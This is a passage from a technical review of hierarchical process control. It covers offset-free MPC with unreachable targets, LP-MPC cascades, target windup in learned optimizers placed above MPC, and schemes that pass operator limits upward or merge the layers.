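The standard guarantees for offset-free MPC, meaning MPC that removes lasting errors, do not cover unreachable targets. One of the conditions Shead and colleagues list for these guarantees is that no limit is active once the plant has settled. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Offset-free model predictive control*, prove stability for nonlinear plants when the mismatch between plant and model is small enough, but they assume that the target is reachable and keep it slightly inside the output limits. A partial override tends to break both assumptions.

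#### How accurate the model has to be

For a stable process with one manipulated variable and one controlled variable, Shead and colleagues prove that when the manipulated variable ends at a limit, the plant settles as close as possible to the target if and only if the model's gain has the same sign as the plant's. The size of the gain doesn't matter because the controller only has to move the variable to the correct limit.

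More variables make the requirement stricter. If a single limit is active in a plant with two manipulated variables, the model's gains for the variable that is still free must be in the right proportion to each other, but overstating them all by the same factor does no harm. If two limits are active, they largely fix the operating point by themselves, and the MPC settles correctly for a range of targets even with significant model errors.

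The pump override in the example plant is one of these safer cases. The pump limit and the temperature limit together determine the steady state, so a moderate error in the gains doesn't change it once the bias has settled.

Suppose the temperature limit is 23, so that only the pump limit binds, and the target is still (25, 20). If the true effect of u2 on temperature is 2.2 and the model uses 2, the MPC settles at u2 = 6.85, while the best value is 6.78. The resulting distances from the target differ by less than 0.1%. Shead and colleagues report that the offset also appears with much smaller model errors than those in their main example. It does here too, but a small error in the gains may barely change the distance from the target. A gain with the wrong sign, or two gains in badly wrong proportion, is a much more serious error.

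An override can change which variable is left free, so a badly estimated gain that previously did no lasting harm may now determine where the plant settles.

#### Estimating the real gains

Shead, Muske and Rossiter propose a remedy in *Adaptive steady-state target optimization using iterative modified gradient-based methods* (2009). Once the plant has settled, their controller estimates the real gains from recent steady states and adds a term to the target calculation to correct for the difference between those gains and the model's. In the same example, it brings the plant to the true nearest point.

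A drawback of the method is that it must deliberately move the plant when the steady states are too similar to reveal the gains. In the example, the targets also converged only if the team applied at most half of each correction. Once the correction stops changing, the method switches off until the target or the estimated disturbance changes. A new operator limit does not restart it directly, but if the model is wrong, the resulting move would probably change the disturbance estimate enough to do so.

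Optimizers above the MPC have the same weakness. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) explains that repeatedly refitting a model to the measurements and then optimizing it can converge to a point that isn't the plant's optimum, because fitting the measurements doesn't guarantee that the model's slopes match the plant's. Modifier adaptation methods correct the slopes directly, but an operator who has just restricted a pump is unlikely to welcome the extra test moves this requires. The plant may therefore have to run at the wrong point throughout a short override.

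### Targets that jump

When the steady-state optimizer above the dynamic part of the MPC is a linear program, a small change can move its solution from one corner of the permitted region to another. Suppose each unit of u1 in the example plant earns 1 and each unit of u2 earns 1.99. The best corner is u = (12, 4), where production is 28. If u2 earns 2.01 instead, the best corner is (0, 10), where production is 10. The 1% price change cuts production by almost two-thirds, although the new corner earns only slightly more than the old one would at the new price.

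Ying and Joseph (1999), in *Performance and stability analysis of LP‐MPC and QP‐MPC cascade control systems*, derived some of the first stability results for this arrangement. Nikandrov (2007), in *Performance Analysis of LP-MPC Cascade Control Systems*, points out that their theorems require a perfect model. He also repeats their warning that a disturbance can make the solution jump between corners, which changes the targets abruptly and can destabilise the MPC. Such jumps seem to happen in practice. Nikandrov and Swartz (2009), in *Sensitivity analysis of LP-MPC cascade control systems*, mention reports of large swings in the calculated targets, and Nikandrov's 2007 thesis cites a 2002 observation that the set of variables at their limits changed more often than disturbances were likely to explain.

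#### One tighter limit on a simulated column

Nikandrov reproduced the problem on a standard benchmark from Shell, a simulated column that separates heavy oil. The model's gains differed from the plant's by amounts within the benchmark's stated uncertainty. The optimizer ran only after the plant had settled at its previous targets.

The targets settled after the optimizer's second run when the lower limit on one temperature (measured as a deviation from normal) was −0.5. Nikandrov then tightened the optimizer's limit to −0.4 and changed nothing else. The MPC remained stable and brought the plant to each new set of targets, but the targets changed with every run of the optimizer and never settled.

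The likely cause was that the optimizer used the temperature to correct its model while the MPC had no target for it. When Nikandrov removed the model error for the temperature, the targets converged slowly. Giving the MPC a target for the temperature worked much better. Running the optimizer in every MPC cycle also stopped the wandering, but control was still poor.

This is the closest result to a partial override in the research on these cascades. It involves a modest change to one limit in only one layer, which an operator in a hurry might also make. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because Nikandrov was looking for cases that went wrong.

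A smaller example shows how targets can alternate forever. Suppose a valve can open to at most 1, the plant's gain is 0.5, and the model's gain is 0.55. The optimizer maximises output, so it sets the target to 0.55, but the plant reaches only 0.50 with the valve fully open. If the optimizer corrects its model by the gap between the measurement and the target, it sets the next target to 0.50. The plant reaches that target exactly, so the gap disappears and the target returns to 0.55. The output stays at 0.50 throughout.

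The cycle ends if the controller compares the measurement with the model's prediction for the actual valve position. The controller then treats the shortfall as an error in the gain, and the correction stays in place.

#### Noise in the targets

Even without a jump, a linear program can amplify measurement noise. The noise enters through the bias, and the optimizer moves whichever variable is free in order to stay exactly on its limits. In one of Nikandrov's cases with two inputs and two outputs, noise with a variance of 0.0013 in one output produced a variance of 0.0074 in the target for the other.

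An override can make the target even more sensitive to noise. Suppose the linear program maximises production in the example plant and the temperature reading is off by 0.5. With u1 at its limit of 12, the optimizer compensates with u2, and the production target moves by 0.25. If the operator clamps u2 at 5 to steady the plant, the optimizer has to compensate with u1, which has less effect on temperature and more on production. The same error then moves the production target by 1, four times as much as before.

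Running the optimizer more often helps when the model is wrong, because each correction is smaller, but it also passes on noise more often. Another approach is to track changes in the active limits explicitly. Bernardino et al. (2022) use an estimated gradient of the cost to detect which limits should be active, so the controller can stop holding the plant at a limit that no longer matters. They show the method is optimal for linear systems with a quadratic cost.

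### Choosing targets that tolerate control error

A plant can also miss a target that is perfectly attainable at steady state, because disturbances keep pushing it away. If the target sits next to a cliff, a small miss is expensive. Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz (2023), in *ARRTOC*, look for targets that remain good when the controller misses them. For a target x, a control error e, a cost f and limits of the form h ≤ 0, their optimizer solves:

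minimise the largest value of f(x + e)

subject to h(x + e) ≤ 0

for every e within a chosen range. The engineer sets the range separately for each variable, based on how far the existing controller lets it stray. The algorithm searches around a candidate target for the errors that cost most or break a limit, moves the candidate away from them, and repeats until it can't improve.

The first realistic test was a simulated bioreactor, in which microbes grow in a continuous flow. If the flow is too fast, it carries the microbes out and production stops (wash-out). The most productive target was a concentration of 9.0 kilograms per cubic metre, with an expected productivity of 4.1. The controller could hold the concentration to within about 1.0 of its target. The error-tolerant target was 8.5, with an expected productivity of 4.0. All ten runs at 9.0 ended in wash-out, but none of the ten at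 8.5 did. A simple safety margin of 1.0 also prevented wash-out, but the error-tolerant target produced 10% more.

In the second test, on a simulated evaporator, the most profitable target lay where three limits met. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven controller tunings. At that target, the plant was outside its limits about 40% of the time with the best tuning and nearly 70% with the worst. With error-tolerant targets, it was outside them around 10% of the time on average. For the weakest controller, these targets lowered expected profit from $89.03 to $58.08 per second but raised actual profit from $23.01 to $49.55.

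The evaporator results probably overstate the method's advantage, because the simulation counted profit as zero whenever the plant was outside a limit and the comparison target had no safety margin, which few engineers would accept. The method's 10% advantage over a simple margin in the bioreactor test is a fairer measure. Both tests used ordinary PI loops (PID without the derivative term), and Ahmed and colleagues leave MPC to future work.

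Error-tolerant targets should help with small overrides, since a target slightly inside the limits may stay reachable when a limit tightens slightly. Covering large overrides this way would sacrifice too much production. In the example plant, a target that stays reachable at any pump limit down to 7 would reduce production by 4.5 units, or 18%, even on days when the pump is working normally. An override can also make the chosen margins too small, because a controller with one variable clamped has fewer ways to keep the others steady.

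### What carries over to a learned optimizer

None of these studies used a learned policy to choose the targets. Their results about unreachable targets, including the offset that Shead and colleagues found, should still apply in full, because they concern the MPC's calculation and not the source of the targets.

Replacing the linear program with a learned optimizer removes the program's jumps between corners. The improvement might be small if the network is trained to imitate the program's solutions, because its output would still have to change very steeply where the program jumped. But in many packages the linear program is the MPC's own target calculation, which stays in place under a learned optimizer. That calculation can then turn smooth targets from the network into targets that jump.

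Packages that minimise squared distance are safer in this respect. As long as the limits and biases stay fixed, the permitted region is convex, and the nearest point in it can't move further than the request does, measured with the same weights. So if a learned optimizer changes its targets in small steps, the attainable targets will also change in small steps. The manipulated variables may still have to move a long way if their gains are small.

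Any optimizer, not just a linear program, can produce the alternating target if it treats a shortfall as evidence of how the plant behaves when the real cause is a limit. A learned policy that takes measured production as an input could make the same error.

The method of Ahmed and colleagues needs only the values and slopes of the cost and the limits, so it also works with learned models. In the bioreactor test, the optimizer used a statistical model fitted to 20 steady-state measurements. A policy trained with the MPC running and realistic disturbances might learn similar margins without the extra algorithm, because each crossing of a limit would lower its reward. But it would learn margins for average conditions, while the worst-case method protects against every error in the chosen range.

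## How the learned policy responds when its targets are not met

So far the learned optimizer in the example has kept sending the same targets, a production of 25 and a temperature of 20, however far short the plant fell. A real optimizer might change them. No trial seems to have tested this with a tightened MPC limit, so the evidence has to come from related work on saturated controllers, safety filters and stacked learned policies.

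### The MPC as part of the plant

A policy trained with the MPC running learns how the plant and the MPC behave together. With L for the MPC's limits and F for the plant's response to a move, each step looks like this:

u = ψ(x, π(x), L)

next x = F(x, u)

If the limits L never change during training, the policy can't learn which effects come from the plant and which come from the limits. An operator who then cuts the pump limit to 7 doesn't change the plant, but does change the system that the policy learned.

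Research on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one learned policy sets goals for another, has long dealt with this problem. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) calculates the upper layer's transition probabilities by summing over every sequence of moves the lower layer might make before the next goal arrives, so those probabilities change whenever the lower layer's behaviour changes. The upper policy's data then mix the effects of its own choices with those of changes in the lower layer, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the two as hard to separate.

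In that research, the lower layer changes gradually because it is still learning. An MPC instead changes all at once when an operator enters a new limit, and it usually changes back later. This is easier to handle in one respect, because software can log exactly which limit changed and when.

While the limits stay fixed, treating the MPC as part of the plant reduces the return only slightly. In freeway simulations by Önür and colleagues, the loss was about 2.4% of the average return, even when the two layers interacted strongly.

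An override is harder for a policy to handle when its inputs don't include limits, as in the air-separation study by Bloor and colleagues. Suppose an operator restricted the air compressor and production fell below customer demand. Only surplus product goes to the tank, so the input for flow into the tank would be zero whether the shortfall was 1% or 30%. The main sign of trouble would be a falling tank level, but a rise in demand would also lower the level, and demand isn't an input either.

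The natural fix is to make the limits an input to the policy. Reiter and colleagues note that adding a clock to the state lets the standard framework describe an environment that changes over time, and adding the limits L should let it describe overrides too. The training runs must then include many different limits, because a network learns nothing useful from an input that never changes during training.

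### A fixed policy mostly repeats itself

Bloor and colleagues stopped training their policy before they tested it. A fixed network with no internal memory computes each target from its current inputs alone. An override changes those inputs by moving the plant, so the target may shift, but it settles once the inputs do. It can't keep climbing in response to the same shortfall. This is an inference from how such a network works, not a test result, and it doesn't establish how far the target might first shift. If the restricted plant is unlike anything in the training data, the new target is hard to predict.

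The network has no memory, but the level of a storage tank can provide a record of the shortfall accumulated over hours. A policy that has learned to produce more when the tank is low will probably raise its target as the override continues. This is reasonable, since the plant will need to replace the missing product.

A fixed policy may also have been sending excessive targets all along. Suppose the example plant could sell everything it made, and training rewarded production. Under the normal limits, with a hard temperature limit, every production target of 28 or more results in production of 28, so training does not favour a target of 28 over one of 40. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) similarly warns that a policy can come to depend on the filter that corrects its actions and perform badly without it. A production target of 40 is harmless as long as the MPC reliably cuts it back.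 But if the temperature limit is soft, with the penalty of 6 used before, the same target takes the temperature to 25.4 during the pump override.

### Target windup

A policy with memory can respond to a missed target by accumulating error even when changing the target no longer has any effect, which is worse than just repeating the target. This is target windup, and it is the same problem that occurs in ordinary PID loops, which add up past errors to remove lasting ones. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes how, when the actuator reaches its limit, the PID controller keeps accumulating error at the same rate although its output no longer has any effect.

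A learned policy could acquire this kind of memory in several ways. An engineer might add the accumulated shortfall to its inputs or use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The policy might also take its own last target as an input, as in Studt and Schildbach's pursuit game. Each of these makes windup possible but not certain.

Suppose a policy for the example plant acts every 15 minutes and raises its production target r1 by a tenth of the current shortfall from 25:

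new r1 = r1 + 0.1(25 − y1)

With the pump limited to 7, production stays at 20.5 and each decision raises the target by 0.45, so after three hours the target has gone from 25 to 30.4. If the temperature limit is hard, the plant's behavior has not changed, because the MPC computes the same u = (7, 6.5) for a target of 30 as for 25. An operator watching production and temperature would see no sign that anything was wrong.

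Then the mechanic clears the pump and the operator restores the limit of 12. With a target of 25, the plant would return to u = (10, 5). With a target of 30 or more, it goes to its maximum production of 28 at u = (12, 4), which is 3 more than it can sell. The target falls by only 0.3 per decision, so for about two hours production stays at 28 and the pump that worried the operator runs at its maximum flow. Production then takes roughly another four hours to come within 0.5 of 25.

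Over the whole episode, the surplus equals the production lost during the override, because the policy's sum of errors has to return to zero. The owner might want this surplus if the plant has a half-empty tank, but it is wasted if there is nowhere to put it.

Windup is well established for optimizers as well as for PID loops. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) explains that a continuous-time optimizer that accumulates its corrections will generally wind up if its output passes through a hard limit. *Anti-windup design for internal model online constrained optimization* (2025) simulated an optimizer following a moving optimum for 45 seconds while limits repeatedly switched on and off. Its anti-windup design tracked the optimum better than the alternatives, most clearly around the switches. Nobody seems to have demonstrated windup in a learned policy above an MPC,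 but it is a fairly safe inference for any policy that behaves like the formula above, because the arithmetic is the same whether that behavior was learned or designed.

### Stopping the drift

The classic remedy, back-calculation, dates from the 1960s. It feeds the difference between what the controller requested and what the actuator did back into the controller. For the example policy, let a1 be the production target that the MPC's target calculation arrived at:

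new r1 = r1 + 0.1(25 − y1) + k(a1 − r1)

When the target is attainable, a1 equals r1 and the last term is zero. During the override, a1 is 20.5. With k = 0.1, the two corrections cancel at r1 = 25, so the target stays there and the plant goes straight back to 25 when the override ends. With a smaller k, the target drifts up before it settles (at 29.5 for k = 0.05). A larger k pulls the target down towards a1. With k = 0.5, it settles at 21.4 and takes nearly five hours to climb back to within 0.5 of 25 after the operator restores the limit.

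A neural network policy may have no formula to which an engineer can add a term. The equivalent is to feed a1 back to the policy as an input, alongside its last request. Önür and colleagues do something similar by including the last value the MPC applied among their policy's inputs. As with the limits, the policy must be trained on cases where a1 differs from the request.

Freezing the target during an override needs no retraining. It works in the example because 25 is still the right target when the pump comes back. But if demand drops to 16 during the override, a frozen target of 25 keeps the plant making 20.5. A better rule blocks only changes that push further against the limit, so the target can still fall. With a recurrent network, the software also has to freeze the network's internal memory. Otherwise, windup continues in that memory and affects the target when the freeze ends.

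Resetting the target is the more cautious choice. When the operator restores the limit, the software sets the target to the plant's current production of 20.5, and the policy continues from there. This avoids a sudden jump in pump flow but loses some production while the plant recovers. The reset has little effect on a policy without memory, because its next decision replaces the reset target within minutes.

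### Learning from targets the MPC never applied

If the policy is still learning during the override, the training data can mislead it even when the target doesn't drift. Suppose the reward is 1 for each unit of production up to 25, minus 1 for each unit beyond that. Under normal limits, a target of 25 earns 25, while a target of 30 leads to a production of 28 and earns 22. During the override, both targets earn 20.5. As training continues, the critic loses the difference of 3 that had kept the target at 25. Exploration noise can then push the target upwards without any apparent loss of reward, but the higher target earns less again once the operator lifts the limit.

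In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a safety filter, whole families of forbidden actions lead to the same next state and reward. They call this action aliasing. A perfect critic assigns the same value to every action in such a family, so it gives the policy no direction in which to improve. The filters correct control moves rather than targets, but a target calculation that minimises squared distance from the policy's targets solves the same kind of problem, so the result should carry over once the plant has settled.

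Changing a target can have no effect over a wide range. When the pump is limited to 7 and the production target is 25, every temperature target from 17.75 upwards gives the same steady state, so the pump limit also stops the policy from learning much about temperature.

Real critics are imperfect, which helps here. Markgraf and colleagues tested two learning algorithms in simulations of a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building energy system. Treating the filter as part of the environment caused no convergence problems. Differentiating through the filter caused them for the algorithm that used a deterministic policy, and took 3 to 12 times as much computation. The usual way of training a policy above an MPC treats the MPC as part of the environment, so it should also be less prone to convergence problems.

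#### What to write down

How the policy learns to respond depends largely on which target goes into the training data. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes four options for when a safeguard changes an action. The table applies them to a moment in the override when the policy sets a target of 30 and the MPC uses 20.5 instead. The penalty is 0.1 times the squared difference between the two targets.

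| What the data record | Target stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 30 | 20.5 |
| The request, with a penalty for the correction | 30 | 11.5 |
| The target actually applied | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Both of the previous two | 30 and 20.5 | 11.5 and 20.5 |

Recording the applied target keeps the data accurate, because a target of 20.5 gives a production of 20.5 before, during and after the override. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action for this reason. Otherwise, the critic attributes outcomes to actions that never reached the plant.

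On-policy algorithms can't use such records, because they learn only from choices the current policy made, and 20.5 wasn't one of them. Krasowski and colleagues therefore think it is better to record the original request for these algorithms. The method in Studt and Schildbach's game is on-policy. Bloor and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm, which can also learn from choices the current policy didn't make, so recording applied targets should be straightforward there.

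The critic also needs the right target for the next step. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training program stores both the proposed and the executed action, and moves the critic's estimate Q towards a value that is roughly:

reward + γ × Q(next state, corrected next action)

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the program passes the policy's next proposal through the safety filter before the critic scores it. The full version adds a term that encourages exploration. If the policy sets targets for an MPC, the program would rerun the target calculation for each stored step, using the limits in force at that time. This takes little compute, but it is possible only if those limits were saved.

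In hierarchical reinforcement learning, *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) stores the state that the lower layer reached as if the upper layer had requested it, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) does so even when the original goal was infeasible. In a plant, production equals the applied target only once the plant has settled. If production has risen from 16 to 20.5 on its way to 25, storing 20.5 as the target wrongly attributes to it the fast rise that a target of 25 caused. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) points out a related flaw, that the rest of the environment still depends on how long the lower layer took. In a plant with storage, that would include the tank level.

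The training program also has to deal with data collected before the limit changed. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) describes a method, HIRO, that replaces each stored goal with one that best explains the lower layer's past moves. In the example, once the operator restores the limit, HIRO would relabel the override data, where u = (7, 6.5), with the targets (20.5, 20). During the override, the training program would have to set aside much of the earlier data, because no target makes the MPC choose u1 = 10 under the tighter limit.

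#### Penalising the shortfall

A penalty for each correction makes a request of 30 score worse than one of 25, so the critic's value estimate has a slope again. This penalty improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmarks. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) uses a similar penalty to teach the upper policy what the lower policy can currently do. It penalizes goals that the lower policy fails to reach within a set number of attempts.

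An override temporarily changes what the lower layer can do. Suppose the pump limit is 7 for a third of the training data, and the policy's inputs don't show when this limit applies. With the same reward as before and a penalty of w times the squared correction, the best single production target is 20.5 + 1/w, up to a maximum of 25. For w = 0.5, the target is 22.5, so the plant would give up 2.5 units of production on every normal day to reduce the penalties on restricted days. A policy with the limit among its inputs could request 25 on normal days and 20.5 on restricted days.

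The penalty weight is also hard to choose. Markgraf and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 2 and found that the larger ones could badly hurt performance on the pendulum. In the navigation task, penalties slightly worsened the results of one of the two algorithms. The best route in that task passes close to the obstacles, much as a profitable plant operates close to its limits.

How a policy responds also depends on its learning rule. Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some standard rules converge to policies that ignore corrections to their actions, while others converge to policies that adapt to them.

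### Waiting for the plant to settle

A policy that acts too soon can mistake a slow plant for a restricted one. Suppose production closes half of its remaining gap every 15 minutes. If the target rises to 25 when production is at 16, production reaches 20.5 after 15 minutes, the same level as during the pump override. After an hour, the two cases are easy to tell apart because production is at 24.4 without the override and 20.5 with it.

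Waiting an hour between decisions therefore removes one source of confusion. It also slows windup but doesn't stop it. The example policy would reach about 26.4 in three hours instead of 30.4. However, a policy that follows hourly electricity prices can't always wait that long.

Returning the MPC's calculated target to the policy lets it distinguish a slow plant from an override sooner. The calculated target is 25 from the start if the plant is merely slow, but 20.5 during the override. This target can't distinguish an override from a fouled heat exchanger, because fouling can also lower the attainable target.

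Manenti and Iannelli's convergence proof relies on the lower layer learning faster than the upper one. In their simulated maze, speeding up the upper layer's learning helped at first, but speeding it up too much kept the policy from reaching the best result. A conventional MPC doesn't learn, so a policy above it learns from a layer that stays the same until an operator changes a limit.

Relearning after a change takes a long time, even for pretrained policies. When Manenti and Iannelli moved the goal to another room of the maze, a pretrained pair of policies needed about 6,816 episodes to converge, compared with 8,620 for an untrained pair. This 21% saving may not carry over to overrides, because the test changed the goal rather than a limit. The air-separation policy took about 42 simulated days to learn, which is longer than many overrides would last. A policy that adapts on the live plant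 would often still be learning the restriction when the operator removes it, and would then have to unlearn it. It looks better to pause learning during overrides and train the policy in a simulator with randomly changed limits.

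## Reporting limits upward, or merging the layers

Training a policy on changing limits helps only if the policy has information about which limits are in force. The MPC already has this information because it reads every limit at the start of each cycle. Designers can pass some of it up to the optimizer or merge the two layers, which removes the target as a source of conflict between them.

### A contract about feasible targets

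Berkel, Wabersich and colleagues (2025), in *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions*, give the upper layer a function that scores a sequence of targets before the MPC receives it. They call it a contract because it describes what the lower layer can do without revealing its model or limits. They had cars in mind, because different companies often build a car's two layers and don't want to share their models. A refinery that buys its learned optimizer and its MPC from different vendors would have the same problem.

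The score comes from the MPC's slacks:

h*(x, r) = the smallest total slack of any plan that starts in state x with targets r

Each plan has to follow the MPC's model and keep the manipulated variables within their hard limits. The slack counts breaches of the plant's other limits, and also breaches of any limits that depend on the targets, such as a maximum distance from a planned path. If h* is zero, the MPC can follow the targets without breaking anything. The upper layer then minimises its own cost J plus a weighted penalty:

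J(r) + w × h*(x, r)

The limits that depend on the targets are essential in a process plant. Without them, the example plant could produce 20.5 with a target of 250 and have no slack. Suppose an engineer therefore requires production to stay within 1 unit of its target. With the pump limited to 7, h* is zero for production targets from 20.5 to 21.5, and 3.5 for a target of 25. If the optimizer loses 1 for every unit by which its target falls below 25, a penalty weight of 2 makes it lower the target to 21.5. With a weight of 0.5 it keeps sending 25, because the penalty is smaller than the loss from lowering the target. As with exact penalties, someone has to choose a large enough weight.

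Berkel and colleagues prove that if h* is zero at the start of a task with a fixed end, and the plant behaves as the MPC's model predicts, the MPC has a plan without slack at every later step. This holds because after the first move of such a plan, the rest of the plan still works.

A second theorem covers plants that run continuously, where the upper layer replans at regular intervals. It requires h* to be zero for the chosen targets, where h* now also counts any disagreement between the two layers' predictions at the upper layer's decision times. The upper layer's plan must end at a steady state, and every steady state it may choose needs a counterpart that the lower layer can hold within its limits. An override can break this last assumption. For example, the target (25, 20) has a counterpart at u = (10, 5) before the pump restriction but none after it.

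#### The driving test

In the simulation, a car travelled at 8.33 metres per second towards an obstacle with a 3-metre radius. A planner chose a heading and a speed for each of the next two seconds, using a simple model in which the car can change heading instantly. An MPC with a more realistic model steered the car and had to keep it within 2 metres of the planned path. Without the contract, the planner chose a path that the car couldn't follow, and the car hit the obstacle. With the contract, the planner chose a path on the other side of the obstacle, and the car passed safely.

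Berkel and colleagues suggest approximating h* with a neural network, but their test used a table of 450 precomputed values. Every path the table accepted was feasible, but so were 26.9% of the paths it rejected. The table probably errs toward rejection because interpolation gives zero only where all the neighbouring entries are zero. A neural network has no such built-in bias, so it could wrongly accept targets as well as wrongly reject them, and accepting an infeasible target voids the guarantee. In a plant, false rejections would matter most near the limits.

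#### When the operator changes a limit

The contract's inputs are the state and the targets. The limits are fixed inside it because they were part of every optimization that produced the training data. If the contract was trained with a pump limit of 12 and the operator then cuts the limit to 7, the contract still gives zero for a production target of 25, so the optimizer does not change its target in response. If the training data instead come from a restricted plant, the contract keeps production low after the restriction ends.

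Adding the limits to the inputs would fix this but require more training data. The driving table had two inputs, with about 21 values for each. Adding one limit at the same resolution would bring the table to about 9,500 entries, and adding ten would bring it to about 8 quadrillion. A neural network can be trained on far fewer samples than a full table contains, but it would still need examples of many combinations of limits.

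Another option is to solve for h* with the limits currently in force instead of approximating it. This is too slow for a car, whose planner compares many paths within a fraction of a second, but fast enough for an optimizer that sends a target every 15 minutes.

In *A hierarchical multirate MPC scheme for interconnected systems extended version*, Farina, Zhang and Scattolini (2017) avoid such exchanges by having the upper layer treat everything it can't predict about the lower layer as a disturbance of bounded size. The designer divides the range of each manipulated variable between the layers in advance. For the example pump, the upper layer might set flows between 1 and 11, and the lower layer could correct them by up to 1 in either direction. This works for linear systems with known bounds. But if the maximum flow were cut to 7, the upper layer could still set 11 until someone recalculated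 the division.

### Remaining capacity at a gas plant

In *Coordinator MPC for maximizing plant throughput* (Aske, Strand and Skogestad, 2008), the unit controllers report their limits upward while the plant runs. The design is for the Kårstø plant in Norway, which separates natural gas and condensate from offshore fields. When every extra tonne of feed earns money, the plant is most profitable at the largest feed it can handle, but the bottleneck moves from one distillation column to another as the composition of the feed changes.

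Each column has its own MPC, which runs once a minute. Alongside its normal work, the MPC solves one more small linear program:

maximise the column's feed, subject to the MPC's own model and limits

Subtracting the column's present feed from the answer gives its remaining capacity. Above the columns, a coordinator MPC runs every three minutes and sets six flows: four feeds, a crossover between the plant's two parallel trains, and the split between two identical columns. It maximises the total feed while keeping the remaining capacity of each of the ten columns above a margin of about 1–2% of that column's feed.

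This extra calculation passes an operator's limit to the coordinator, so nobody has to copy it by hand. In the example plant, with production in place of feed, the calculation would give a maximum of 28 normally and 20.5 after the pump override. If the plant is making 25, the remaining capacity drops from 3 to −4.5 in the next cycle, before production has changed. At Kårstø's cycle times, the change should reach the coordinator within about four minutes.

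Aske and colleagues tested this on a detailed simulator of part of the plant. Ten hours into the run, they tightened the quality limit on the bottom product of a butane splitter that was already at full capacity. The splitter's remaining capacity fell by about 2 tonnes per hour. The coordinator responded by sending more material to the other train and reducing the feed to the first. Total feed had to fall, but it fell slowly because the splitters are a long way downstream of the feeds.

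This is a partial override with the upper layer in closed loop, and the upper layer adapted to it correctly. The coordinator was a conventional MPC, but the signal it used would be just as useful to a learned policy. Training a policy on the ten capacities would also be much easier than training it on the limits behind them, because an engineer could vary the capacities at random in a simulator without reproducing every combination of operator settings.

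The plant sometimes exceeded its capacity even when that capacity was known. Earlier in the same run, while the coordinator was raising the feeds, the remaining capacity of the other butane splitter fell just below zero despite a margin of 1.6 tonnes per hour. Aske and colleagues expect engineers to set the margin after watching the coordinator for some time.

A more awkward problem is that the coordinator treats every limit as a fact about the plant. If the operator tightened the quality limit for an afternoon and forgot to restore it, the coordinator would keep sending material around the splitter indefinitely. Every target would be reachable, so the layers would no longer conflict, and the clearest sign that something needed attention would be gone.

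### Asking each unit how far it can go

One capacity figure per unit isn't enough when the layers share more than one variable. With the pump at 7, the example plant can make 20.5 at a temperature of 20 but only 17.5 at a temperature of 14. An optimizer that received only the 20.5 figure could still set a target of 20.5 at a temperature of 14, which the plant can't reach.

Lu (2014), in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control*, describes a Honeywell design that handles several shared variables. A master MPC with a coarse model of the whole refinery manages production, stocks and product quality, and sends its decisions to the existing MPC on each unit. Lu is concerned that a decision the units can carry out now may become impossible when their limits change. A unit given an impossible decision breaks its limits for as long as the decision stands.

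The master therefore queries the units. In Lu's example, a hydrocracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, has a feed of 33. The master sends the hydrocracker's MPC a request to maximise the feed within all the unit's limits. The MPC returns the maximum, 38, and a list of the other limits that bind at that point. The master then uses 38 as a proxy limit, a single number that replaces all the limits inside the unit. If an operator tightens one of those limits, the next query returns a lower number.

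For two shared variables, the master sends the unit eight queries. Four move one variable up or down while the other stays fixed, and four move both at once along the diagonals. Each reply is a point on the edge of what the unit can do. If the master joins the eight points into a polygon and stays inside it, the unit can carry out any decision the master makes, provided the unit's model is linear and accurate.

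The polygon can leave out useful attainable points. Suppose the example plant is at (16, 14) with the pump limited to 7, and the master's preferred point is (25, 20). The eight replies include (17.5, 14), (19, 17) and (16, 20), but not the best attainable point, (20.5, 20). The point in the polygon nearest to (25, 20) is (19, 17), so the plant goes there first. New queries from (19, 17) take it to (19, 20), and a third round takes it to (20.5, 20). The plant loses a little production on the way but never receives an unreachable target.

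The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of shared variables. The same pattern of directions needs 80 queries for four variables and 242 for five. Lu lists finding a better method for more than four variables as future work.

Honeywell tested the cascade in simulation on a year of data from a customer's refinery, covering nine process units and three shutdowns of 5 to 35 days. According to Lu, the refinery had been giving away about $65 million a year by making its products better than the specifications required, and the cascade could recover about $22 million of that. Both dollar figures are the vendor's estimates for a product it was trying to patent. The $22 million is the value of coordinating the whole refinery, so it doesn't show how much the proxy limits contributed.

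The list of binding limits may be the most useful part of the reply for handling overrides. The Kårstø coordinator receives only a smaller capacity, whereas Honeywell's master receives the name of the limit responsible. Software could then compare that limit with its documented value and show it to an engineer.

### One controller instead of two

An economic MPC has profit or cost as its objective instead of distance from a target. It can choose the operating point and the moves that lead there in one optimization. No target passes between layers, which rules out unreachable targets, gaps between requested and applied targets, and target windup.

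Merging the layers also lets the controller make better compromises. In the low-demand case with the pump cut to 4, the layered design settled at the same point regardless of the fuel price. An economic MPC would choose the best point for each price, which would lower the loss from 8.4 to 6 when fuel is cheap and from 9.6 to 9 when it is expensive.

The controller still needs a good model, and this is where learning comes in. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an MPC with a wrong model can, under certain conditions, still make the best possible moves if its cost function compensates for the error. Let V(x) be the lowest total cost that the real plant can achieve from state x onwards, and Q(x, u) the lowest total if it makes the move u first. The corrected cost of one step is:

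corrected cost = Q(x, u) − γ × V(next state according to the model)

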